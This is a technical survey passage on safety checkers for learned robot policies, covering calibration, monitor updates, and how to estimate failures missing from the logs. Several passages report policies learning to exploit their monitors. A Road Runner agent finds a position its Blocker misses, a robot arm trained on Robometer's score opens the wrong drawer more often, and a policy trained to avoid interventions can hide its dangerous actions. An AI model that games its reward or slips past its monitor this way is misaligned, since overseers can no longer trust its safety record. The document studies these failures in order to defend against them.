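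*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a learned checker called a Blocker. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program learn an Atari game and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers chose what counted as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. They trained the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions and set its threshold low enough to avoid misses. The Blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. It prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Pong*, it also worked on other programs, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

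The *Pong* player never became safe enough to play without the Blocker. It still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games after it had mastered the game. When Saunders and colleagues stopped its learning, the rate fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero if the player also always chose its top-rated action. They concluded that the player kept forgetting what it had learned. A low rate of attempted accidents is therefore a poor reason to remove a checker while the policy is still learning.

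They also calculated what rare failures do to the cost of labelling:

labelling time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. A person took 0.8 seconds per label and one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples required about 4.4 hours of labeling. Once the player had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. A team that waits until its robots work well before training a checker faces the same problem.

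In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use separate stores to train a robot's safety critic. The critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a short period, and learns from a fixed mix of safe and unsafe moments. They argue that without the unsafe store, the critic would see mostly safe data as the policy improved, forget earlier kinds of failure and miss more of them. When they disturbed the robot's movements or pushed it, the complete system kept it upright more often than two alternatives did. But their main experiments don't include a version without the unsafe store, so they don't show how much it contributed.

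The case for keeping old failures is still strong, because storage is cheap and the experiments of Lipton and colleagues show the harm that forgetting can do. However, training on the stored failures distorts the checker's scores. If failures make up half of the training examples, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of only about 1.9% in the warehouse, where 0.21% of crossings would end in a collision. The team has to convert the scores before comparing them with limits such as 0.5%. The store also contains only recorded failures, so it will not include a collision that the checker has always prevented.

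### Policies that learn from the checker

The policy's performance affects the checker's data. Many teams also train the policy on the checker's scores or interventions, which rewards the policy for exploiting the checker's mistakes.

This happened to Saunders and colleagues in the game *Road Runner*, where they counted dying on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the level and collect more points. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and the player lost reward whenever the Blocker stepped in. Deaths were rare until, after 16 million frames, the player learned to wait for its enemy in the top right corner, a position that the Blocker apparently did not recognise as dangerous. The death rate then rose almost to what it was without a Blocker.

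The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. The fix did not eliminate the deaths, and it was possible only because somebody had noticed them.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with Robometer, a model that grades robot videos. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and it sometimes failed by opening the upper drawer instead. The researchers trained the policy in simulation on different signals, then tested each version in 120 trials on a real arm.

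| Training signal | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on the true outcome improved the policy without making it open the wrong drawer much more often, so the learned score caused the problem. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, because it looked good for both versions.

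Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.85 for separating successes from all failures. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts was only 0.54, barely better than guessing, but this had little effect on the overall figure because those attempts made up just a sixth of the failures. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. For example, doubling the weight of both relative to the other failures would raise successes from 17% to 26% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 21%.

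Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict the results of a second task, in which the arm had to stack a particular cube. Before training the policy, they predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and it did not rise in the other two. They also found a repair that needs no extra labels. They scored each video again after digitally returning the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions, so that the policy gained nothing by moving them. With this change, wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.9 points in simulation.

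Robometer graded finished attempts in these experiments and did not stop the robot. The same effect is likely when a policy is trained on the score of a checker that runs during operation, because the explanation depends only on which outcomes score well. Training a policy to avoid interventions may have similar results. Suppose a policy attempts 100 dangerous actions of a kind that the checker catches 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. The checker makes 100 stops and misses 100 dangerous actions. If the policy then learns to avoid 90 of the first kind and none of the second, stops fall to 19. This drop overstates the improvement in safety, because 91 dangerous actions still get through. The checker's miss rate also rises from 50% to 83%.

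Ju and colleagues penalize their policy during training for proposing actions that differ from those the safety filter would allow. This is reasonable, since a policy that the filter constantly overrides works badly, and their robot did fall less often. But because the penalty trains the policy to agree with the filter, fewer interventions are not independent evidence that the policy is safer.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used a learned judge of this kind on real work. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that learns from its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot. A separate network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for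 failure. The system grades every action by how the estimate changes afterward. If the estimate falls from 100 steps to 40 over the next 50 steps, the robot has gained ten steps. Actions that gain enough receive the label "positive", and the next policy trains on all the actions and their labels. In use, the robot runs the policy with the label set to "positive".

The method more than doubled successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original pre-trained networks instead of the previous round's versions, which they found helped avoid drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same method to humanoid robots in shops and also restarts from pre-trained networks each round.

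In both systems, the value function only labels training data and does not act as a safety checker. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* states that the robot never uses it while working. Neither project reports that the policy learned to exploit the value function's errors. But if a team reused such a value function as a failure monitor, the policy would already have been trained to do what it scores highly, so the remaining failures would tend to be ones it wrongly scores as progress. Human success labels limit this risk because an attempt labeled as a failure lowers the value estimates, but this only works if the person labeling it notices the failure.

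Amin and colleagues always label human corrections as positive, which could also pass on errors. They call this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. In the experiments with the AI supervisor Astra, some takeovers ruined attempts that the robot had completed alone, and this rule would have taught the policy to copy those takeovers.

### Retraining that worked

Some experiments show that retraining a checker on data it helped to produce can yield a better system. Sirius-RM, the monitor of Liu and colleagues, learned from takeovers that its own alarms had prompted, yet the combined success rate of robot and human helper rose between the second and third rounds on all four tasks, for example from 83.5% to 92.5% for packing coffee pods. The helper could decide not to take over after an alarm, so an alarm did not automatically become a failure label. That protects against the kind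 of permanent refusal seen at the blind corners. The training data also still included the fully supervised first round.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, retraining the policy and its safety barrier on collected data reduced the share of faulty runs that left the safe region from 46% to 0.6% and raised the share that completed the task from 7% to 56%. These large gains come from a single update, and Liu and colleagues tested only three rounds. A few successful rounds are weak evidence about the long run, because the program in *Road Runner* seemed safe for 16 million frames before it found the gap in its Blocker.

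### People who alter the log

People can also change the data deliberately. Perdomo and colleagues include strategic classification in their theory, in which people adjust their own details to get a better decision from a model. Someone with access to a robot's log can also add, change or delete records. A site manager whose bonus depends on a low accident rate might leave out minor collisions, while an outsider might plant false records to make a dangerous place look safe. Retraining on the altered log would carry its errors into the checker, and the checker's later decisions might prevent the robot from recording evidence that would correct them. Teams can reduce this risk by limiting who can edit the log, keeping an unalterable copy of the original records, and investigating sudden changes in the number of failures reported at one site.

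## Updating a checker when the robot or its surroundings change

A checker can suddenly stop working even if nobody has changed it, because its scores depend on the policy it monitors. Checkers that read the policy's activations are the most vulnerable, since retraining the policy changes what those activations mean. The alarm in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* depends on both the policy and a learned safety barrier, and in one test system the two had to be retrained together. Dimmer light, a knocked camera or worn gripper pads can also change the scores, usually without warning.

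Monitors that don't use the policy's activations still depend on its behaviour. The detector in *Foresight* uses only camera images and the policy's planned actions, so a team can move it between policies. On a real arm, a detector trained on runs of π0.5, a large VLA, had an AUROC of 0.94 on runs of ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. This may be because π0.5 recovers from mistakes. If it misses the toy lion it should pick up first, it may pick up the banana and then return to the lion, whereas ACT may fail. A detector trained on ACT may therefore flag a recovery as a failure, so an improved policy could set off more false alarms.

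The monitor in *ActProbe* (2026) checks the policy's actions for signs of failure and also uses the written instruction. When transferred from one VLA to another without retraining, it had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70 across six task categories, which is better than guessing but weak for a safety device.

### Poor ranking and misplaced thresholds

An update can stop the scores from ranking failures above successes, or it can preserve the ranking but leave the threshold τ at the wrong value. The invented example below gives the highest risk score in each of eight episodes, before and after two possible updates.

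| Policy | Four successes | Four failures | AUROC | Errors with τ = 0.5 | Fewest errors with any τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Update A | 0.55, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Update B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

After update A, raising τ to 0.75 removes every error. After update B, no threshold works well, because moving τ doesn't change the order of the scores. If failures and successes have the same distribution of scores, a threshold that flags 10% of successes flags only 10% of failures.

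A monitor that ranks risky moments well may still not give useful alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blacked out part of a simulated robot's camera image, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. A simple monitor of the policy's activations identified the moments just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. This figure is optimistic because the test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training runs. When they shifted the image instead, the same monitor scored 0.689.

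The monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on unaltered images. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual time-step scores, and each episode has many steps at which the score can cross it. Some of the warnings may have been correct, though, since the policy failed in 43% of ordinary episodes.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal prediction avoids this mistake if the team calibrates on whole episodes. For a false-alarm target of 10%, the steps are:

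1. Collect 99 successful runs that the checker did not train on.
2. Take the highest risk score from each run, since one high score is enough for an alarm.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set τ to the 90th smallest, and raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds it.

With N successful runs and a target of α, τ is the kth smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A new successful run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th smallest calibration score.

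This method needs at least nine successful runs for a 10% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. The lower target would suit the warehouse fleet better, because a 10% false-alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms a month. The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 99 runs and a 10% target, the true false-alarm rate for one set typically lies between about 5% and 16%.

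The claim that all 100 places are equally likely assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs of one policy under constant conditions are exchangeable. Ninety-nine runs of the old version followed by one run of a new version generally are not, because the new version may tend to score higher. New tasks cause the same problem. *SAFE* calibrated its detector on successful runs of familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. False alarms stayed close to the target in two of five benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three.

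### How updates and interventions break the guarantee

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that sets its safety distance based on how far pedestrians have strayed from their predicted paths. People behave differently in front of a slow car than in front of an accelerating one. Changing the car's policy therefore changes the prediction errors, which changes the distance the car needs, which changes the policy again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states more generally that a threshold calibrated under a given policy is valid only for that policy.

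Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues bridge each update with an extra margin:

new distance = calibrated distance + β × largest change in the car's commands

β is an upper limit on how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change. Suppose the calibrated distance is 1.5 metres, the update changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², and β is 0.4 metres per m/s². The car then keeps 1.7 metres until the team has collected new runs and recalibrated. The weak point is β, because the team needs a reliable limit on the reactions of people whose behaviour it cannot model.

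Another approach weights each old run according to how likely it would be under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that weighting individual runs does not account for the fact that the new policy was learned from the earlier data.

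A checker's own stops also break exchangeability, even if the policy never changes. Suppose a team recalibrates every month on the latest month's completed successes, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. In the first month, the checker stops the highest-scoring tenth of the runs that would have succeeded. The next calibration set contains only the other 90%, so the new threshold also cuts off the top tenth of those. The actual false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19% and then 27%, and after n rounds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. By the seventh round, the checker stops more than half of the runs that would have succeeded. Keeping the original calibration runs would prevent this as long as nothing else had changed.

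### Calibrating on failures

A team can limit misses instead of false alarms by calibrating the checker on failures. Luo (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describes a warning system that misses at most a chosen share of dangerous situations, and notes that data on these situations can be very expensive to collect.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works with a few dozen failures. A person watches runs of the policy, often in simulation, and stops any that look unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an error example. In use, the checker raises an alarm if the robot's state comes within distance r of any error example.

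To choose r, the team measures the distance from each error example to its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances. With 25 examples and a miss limit of 20%, 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21, so r is the 21st smallest distance. The checker then catches at least 80% of unsafe runs on average. The same examples define and calibrate the danger zone, so the team doesn't need to hold any back. The lowest miss limit that 25 examples can support is 1/26, or about 4%.

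The guarantee covers alarms up to the moment when the person would have stopped the run, so it does not ensure an earlier warning. It also does not limit false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues reduced by also measuring how close the robot was to known safe states.

One test used simulated flights of a quadcopter that steered through a gate using a camera. One person stopped 45 of 200 flights. On flights held out of training, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

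A change in conditions does the most damage when it brings failures that the examples lack. Feldman and colleagues varied where another simulated quadcopter started, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When the examples included both kinds of collision, the miss rate stayed near the 5% limit whatever the new mix. When one kind was absent, the miss rate rose steeply as that kind became more common. They also give an upper bound for the miss rate after a change:

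miss rate ≤ ε + [N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

Here ε is the original limit, and d measures the difference between the old and new distributions of errors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With 25 examples and a 5% limit, a d of 0.1 raises the bound to 23%. The bound can be far above the measured rate, which hardly changed when the examples covered both kinds of collision.

Acting on the checker's output can itself change how the robot behaves and where it fails. Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter collided in 52% of flights when unmodified, and in 32% when they made it avoid the danger zone at all times. The remaining collisions moved to obstacle corners outside the zone. The checker could not warn of them because the robot's errors now occurred only where it had predicted none.

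A different design intervened only when the policy's planned path entered the zone, which raised an alarm. It then steered the quadcopter towards a past safe flight. The collision rate fell to 14%. The robot behaved as it had during calibration until the alarm, so the threshold remained valid. These rates come from only 50 flights per method, but the second design also did better in a larger set of simulations.

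### Refitting the last layer after every episode

Training on deliberately altered scenes can prepare a checker for some changes, but a team will not foresee them all. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning from the outcome of each episode. It updates the ranking and the threshold by separate rules.

The monitor starts as a small network trained on a VLA's activations. Its hidden layers, which stay fixed after deployment, supply a list of 130 numbers, z, at each policy call. The last layer multiplies these by 130 weights, θ, and adds the results to give the risk score θ·z. After each episode, the system chooses new weights that minimise

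Σ (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum covers all episodes since deployment. Each has the same total weight when it is new, however long it lasted, and that weight slowly fades. The second term is an anchor that penalises departures from the original weights, θ₀, so the monitor begins by ranking episodes as it did before deployment. (The full formula has another small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large.)

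A simplified case with a single weight, z always equal to 1 and no fading shows how the anchor works. After n episodes, the best weight is

θ = (number of failures + aθ₀) / (n + a)

If a is 10 and the original estimate is 0.2, six failures in ten episodes raise the estimate to 0.4. After 54 failures in 90 episodes, it reaches 0.56, close to the observed rate of 0.6.

The threshold moves only after a success, because only a success can show that an alarm was false. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, each false alarm raises τ by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore settles where one success in ten sets off an alarm.

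This adaptive threshold does not need exchangeability, but its guarantee is weaker. After S successes, the false-alarm rate over the whole period is within 21/S of the target. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but after 100 it is 21 points, too wide to be useful. Because the rate is averaged over the whole period, a long stretch with few false alarms can hide a recent burst of them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another adaptive method, AdaptNC, likewise guarantees only a long-run average.

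Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every episode. On the simulated tasks they had used to design the method, this flagged 29% of failures with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 94% and 8.2% under the success-only rule. Updating after every episode limits alarms to 10% of all episodes, including failures. If a third of episodes fail, the checker can therefore flag at most 30% of the failures, even with no false alarms. In the warehouse, where 0.21% of crossings would end in a collision, the two rules would behave almost identically.

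The 94% figure includes alarms raised at the end of an episode, so it is not evidence of early warning. Failed attempts in this simulator always run to the time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure with about 10% false alarms.

### Results in simulation and on recorded runs

Jadhav and colleagues fixed their settings before testing the monitor on five sets of simulated tasks with unannounced changes, such as new lighting, a moved camera or worn grippers. The updated monitor ranked failures better than a frozen copy on four of the five, with AUROC gains of 0.02 to 0.05. On the test they had named in advance as the main one, the gain was 0.030, and its uncertainty range just reached zero. The two monitors showed no clear difference on the fifth set, which used a policy they had fine-tuned themselves.

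The overall false-alarm rate was 8 to 9% on every set. But when the lighting and objects changed together, it was 19 to 37%, compared with 14 to 28% for the frozen monitor.

The real-robot evidence is 434 recorded runs of four VLAs. Jadhav and colleagues replayed the recordings through the policies to recompute the activations, so the monitor never ran live on a robot. Partway through each sequence, the task or the policy version changed without notice. The frozen monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536 after the switch, while the updated monitor's was 0.656. Both scored 0.53 over the first ten runs on the new task or version. Over runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51.

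Some of this gain may come from having more data, because the frozen monitor had learned from only ten runs. For one of the VLAs, the frozen monitor's AUROC was as low before the switch (0.582) as after it (0.581), so the updates improved a monitor that was already weak rather than reversing a decline caused by the switch. Even at 0.656, the updated monitor ranks about a third of failure–success pairs in the wrong order. Each monitor also had only five runs for calibration, which is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

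Updating a checker can make it worse when nothing has changed. On the original real task, the updated monitor scored 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one and 0.68 for a *SAFE* detector trained on the same runs. The few new outcomes apparently added more noise than information.

### Freezing, resetting or retraining

The table compares the main options by AUROC after a change. The simulated results come from the only test set on which Jadhav and colleagues ran all five.

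| Response to a change | Recorded real runs | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old monitor frozen | 0.536 | 0.719 |
| Reset when a statistical test detects a change | 0.543 | 0.671 |
| Reset at the exact moment of the change | 0.613 | 0.684 |
| Retrain on all labelled episodes | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| Refit the last layer after every episode | 0.656 | 0.752 |

Resetting discards what the monitor has learned, which may explain why it did worse than freezing in simulation. The change detector was also unreliable. It typically reacted 17 episodes late on the tasks used for design, and it fired for only one of the four VLAs on the real recordings. A team usually knows when it has installed a new policy on its robot, so a reset at that exact moment is a fairer comparison. The last-layer refit beats that reset by only 0.04 on the real runs.

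Full retraining also took more computation, with refits taking up to 13.8 seconds on a small onboard computer. The last-layer monitor needed about 2 milliseconds per policy call. Updating the whole network after every episode barely changed its hidden layers and did not clearly improve on freezing them.

These results favour frequent small updates, but not necessarily this exact method. On four of the five simulated test sets, a version without the anchor ranked failures slightly better. On one of those four, a simple measure of how unusual the activations looked did better still. It scored 0.805 without using any outcomes, while the updated monitor scored 0.748. The anchor helped on the real recordings, though, where outcomes were few.

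The method also depends on correctly recorded outcomes. Reversing a fifth of them lowered the AUROC on all five simulated sets and on the real recordings. In the main tests, every episode continued after an alarm, so its outcome was always known, although a separate test simulated stops.

A warehouse team would have to change the settings, because its failures are much rarer. At the published rate of fading, all past crossings together never weigh more than 1,000 new crossings, which would include about two collisions, so the monitor would soon lose what it had learned about most kinds of failure. Turning the fading off made almost no difference in simulation, so the team could turn it off and keep its old collision data.

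Checking whether an update has damaged the ranking is also slow. With 20 failures and 20 successes, a checker with random scores would have an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of tests, so a fall from 0.62 to 0.536 could easily go unnoticed. If the checker stops 90% of collisions, the fleet needs about a month to record 20 collisions.

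## Estimating missing failures from the logs

A log contains some evidence about the failures it is missing. If many kinds of failure occur only once in a month, there are probably more kinds that haven't occurred yet. If two ways of detecting incidents rarely find the same ones, both are probably missing many incidents. Statisticians have formulas for both cases, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for robot logs.

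### Kinds of failure that have not occurred yet

Good–Turing estimation predicts how often new kinds of failure will turn up. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The team sorts its n recorded failures into types and counts the types that occur exactly once, f₁. Then

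share of future failures that will be of unseen types ≈ f₁ / n

If the warehouse team sorts a month's 210 collisions into types and 12 types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next recorded collision is of a type not in the log is 12/210, or 5.7%. About six of the next 100 recorded collisions should be of such types.

This works if the collisions are independent and conditions stay the same, because each of the 210 collisions was then equally likely to come last. Only 12 of them would have been new to the team if they had come last, because each is the only one of its type in the log. The next collision therefore has about a 12 in 210 chance of being new.

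The estimate doesn't show how many unseen types there are, which affects how long it would take to find them. Suppose two fleets each have ten collisions a month. One faces ten hazards that each cause a collision once a month on average, and the other faces 1,000 that each cause one every 100 months on average. After a year, every hazard in the first fleet has almost certainly caused a collision, compared with about 11% of those in the second. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that in cases like the second, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can afford.

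The estimate also depends heavily on how the team defines the types. With broad types such as "hit a vehicle" and "hit a shelf", every type has occurred many times and the estimate is zero. If the type also includes the aisle, the load and the lighting, perhaps 150 of the 210 collisions are each the only one of their type, and the estimate is 71%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect with 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of recordings in states with few examples. In another set of recordings, divided more finely still, about 95% were in states with fewer than five examples. However, the paper calculates these shares from how often each state appeared, not from the states seen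 once. A state that never appeared counts as 0%, so the figures describe thin coverage but can't measure what is missing altogether.

How a team should define a failure type depends on what it will use the types for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Similarly, two collisions could belong to the same type if training the checker on one helps it catch the other. The team can test this by leaving one group of collisions out of training and measuring whether the checker still catches them.

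### When failures come in bundles or conditions change

*STADS* (2018) applied Good–Turing estimation to software testing by treating newly discovered program behaviour like a newly discovered species. Testers have since found two ways this method goes wrong, both relevant to robots.

New types of failure often appear together. Suppose 12 types of collision each occur in only one of the month's 90 shifts. The ordinary estimate divides 12 by 90, which gives a 13% chance that the next shift will bring a new type. But if a leaking roof caused seven of the 12 in one shift, and the other five occurred in separate shifts, the 12 types come from only six shifts and the chance is closer to 6/90, or 7%. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) recommends this correction, which counts the samples that contain a once-seen type instead of counting the types. On eight real programs,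 its median error was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

The opposite error occurs when the testing changes. Many software testing tools build new tests from earlier ones that reached unexplored parts of a program, so the chance of triggering a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on them might stop when the testing needed to run orders of magnitude longer. A robot fleet changes similarly when each policy update lets it take on new jobs. The 5.7% applies only to failures that the log can record, and only for last month's jobs, policy and checker.

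### A limit that stays valid under repeated checking

Good–Turing gives a best guess, but a team deciding whether it has tested enough usually wants an upper limit. A team that recalculates an ordinary limit every week and stops testing once it looks low enough will tend to stop when the limit is low by chance. Li and colleagues provide a limit that stays valid however often the team recalculates it.

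The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the team wants to rule out a 5% chance that the next test run produces a new type of failure. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which is multiplied by 1.05 after a run without a new type and by 0.05 after a run with one. If the chance is 5%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 62 runs in a row with no new type, the stake passes 20, and the team can rule out a 5% chance with 95% confidence. The rule of three would need about 60 runs, but the team would have to fix that number in advance.

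The full method divides the stake among bets of different sizes and starting points, because the many new types found early in testing would otherwise wipe out the stake. It also relies on the fact that, under constant conditions, the chance of meeting an unseen type can only fall as the team discovers more types.

Li and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. Their limit was tighter than the standard limits based on Good–Turing, but they still needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10% per session. When an imperfect automatic grader labeled most sessions and the researchers obtained correct labels for a random share, they needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

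The method has no published test on robots. A 10% limit would be useless in the warehouse, where all collisions together affect 0.21% of crossings, so the team would need far more runs to set a useful one. The method can handle a change in conditions only if the team knows how much more or less common each situation will become and the test runs include every situation that will occur. The method also ignores severity. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to observe could be arbitrarily bad.

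### Sorting failures into types automatically

All these estimates need someone to sort the failures by type, which is slow with thousands of videos. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated the sorting in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Their software first selects frames from before and after each recorded failure, skipping frames that look much like their neighbours. A vision-language model then writes an explanation of what went wrong. A language model groups the explanations several times using differently worded instructions, merges the results into one list of named types, and assigns each failure to a type. Failures that fit no type count as outliers.

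The first of the three datasets contains 130 failures by kitchen robots, 100 of them simulated, which experts had already sorted into eight types. The second has 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers. The third consists of collisions by a simulated robot navigating an office. In these collisions, the software found failure types such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps.

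On the kitchen data, the software's list covered all eight expert types, while a single round of grouping covered 90% on average. The assignments of individual failures had an F1 score of 86%. The explanations were less reliable. Another language model judged that they agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated cases but only 57% of real ones.

Those mistakes matter for Good–Turing because its estimate depends on the number of types seen once. If wrong explanations made ten ordinary warehouse collisions look unique, f₁ would rise from 12 to 22 and the estimate from 5.7% to 10.5%. Merging unusual failures into broad groups would lower the estimate. It is therefore worth having a person review every once-seen type and every outlier, which takes much less work than reviewing the whole log.

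The failure types can also show where to collect more data. Gupta and colleagues gathered 40,000 extra training samples for the office robot in places that resembled its known failures, such as spots close to featureless walls. After retraining, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. This is good evidence for targeting known weaknesses, but it comes from one simulated robot, and the retraining was of the robot's policy rather than a checker. Because the method starts from recorded failures, it can't show where to collect data on types missing from the log.

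### Incidents that nobody recorded

Some incidents are missing from the logs because nobody recorded them. If the warehouse has two ways of detecting collisions, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many both missed. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists developed it to count animals by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged animals turn up in a second.

Suppose the bump sensors find 60 incidents in a month, staff reports find 40, and 24 are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 24 of the 60 incidents that the sensors found, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. In general,

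estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different incidents: 36 found only by the sensors, 16 found only by staff, and 24 found by both. The number found by neither can be estimated as 36 × 16 / 24 = 24. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses the same formula to estimate unregistered deaths from official and church records.

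The team needs the individual incidents, not just the two totals, so that it can match them. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) had no shared identifier for patients, so they matched them by postcode, gender and date of birth. A warehouse team would match incidents by time and place, so a wrong clock would cause errors. If the team missed six of the 24 matches, the estimated total would rise to 133.

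*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) lists the usual assumptions, which are that the sources are independent, the population does not change during the count, and every member is equally likely to appear in a given sample. The last assumption is doubtful for collisions, since a hard impact both triggers the sensor and attracts attention. The table shows how the same counts of 60, 40 and 24 could arise, on average, from 200 incidents.

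| Impact | True number | Found by sensors | Found by staff | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 40 | 28 | 22.4 |
| Light | 150 | 20 | 12 | 1.6 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The formula still gives 100, so the team would think it had missed 24 incidents when it had missed 124. The estimate is too low because both sources tend to miss light impacts, even though they are independent within each row. Estimating each row separately would give the right totals on average, provided the team can tell hard impacts from light ones. But with only one or two light incidents on both lists, the estimate for light impacts would be very uncertain. If there were also 50 scrapes that neither source could detect, no calculation on these lists would reveal them.

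One source can also influence the other. If a sensor alert prompts staff to file a report, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when staff don't report what the sensor has already recorded, because this shrinks the overlap. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian records, notes that neither independence nor equal chances of detection can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking two for dependence requires a third.

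A third source helps but does not solve the problem. Braeye and colleagues simulated 5,000 disease cases and three surveillance systems under eight sets of conditions, including referrals between systems and uneven detection by age and place. None of the five methods they tried was unbiased under all eight. Under the most complicated conditions, methods that allowed one detection to affect the next came within 20 to 30% of the true total. They recommend working out in advance how the sources depend on each other. They also mention an older test, dropping one source at a time to see how much the estimate changes.

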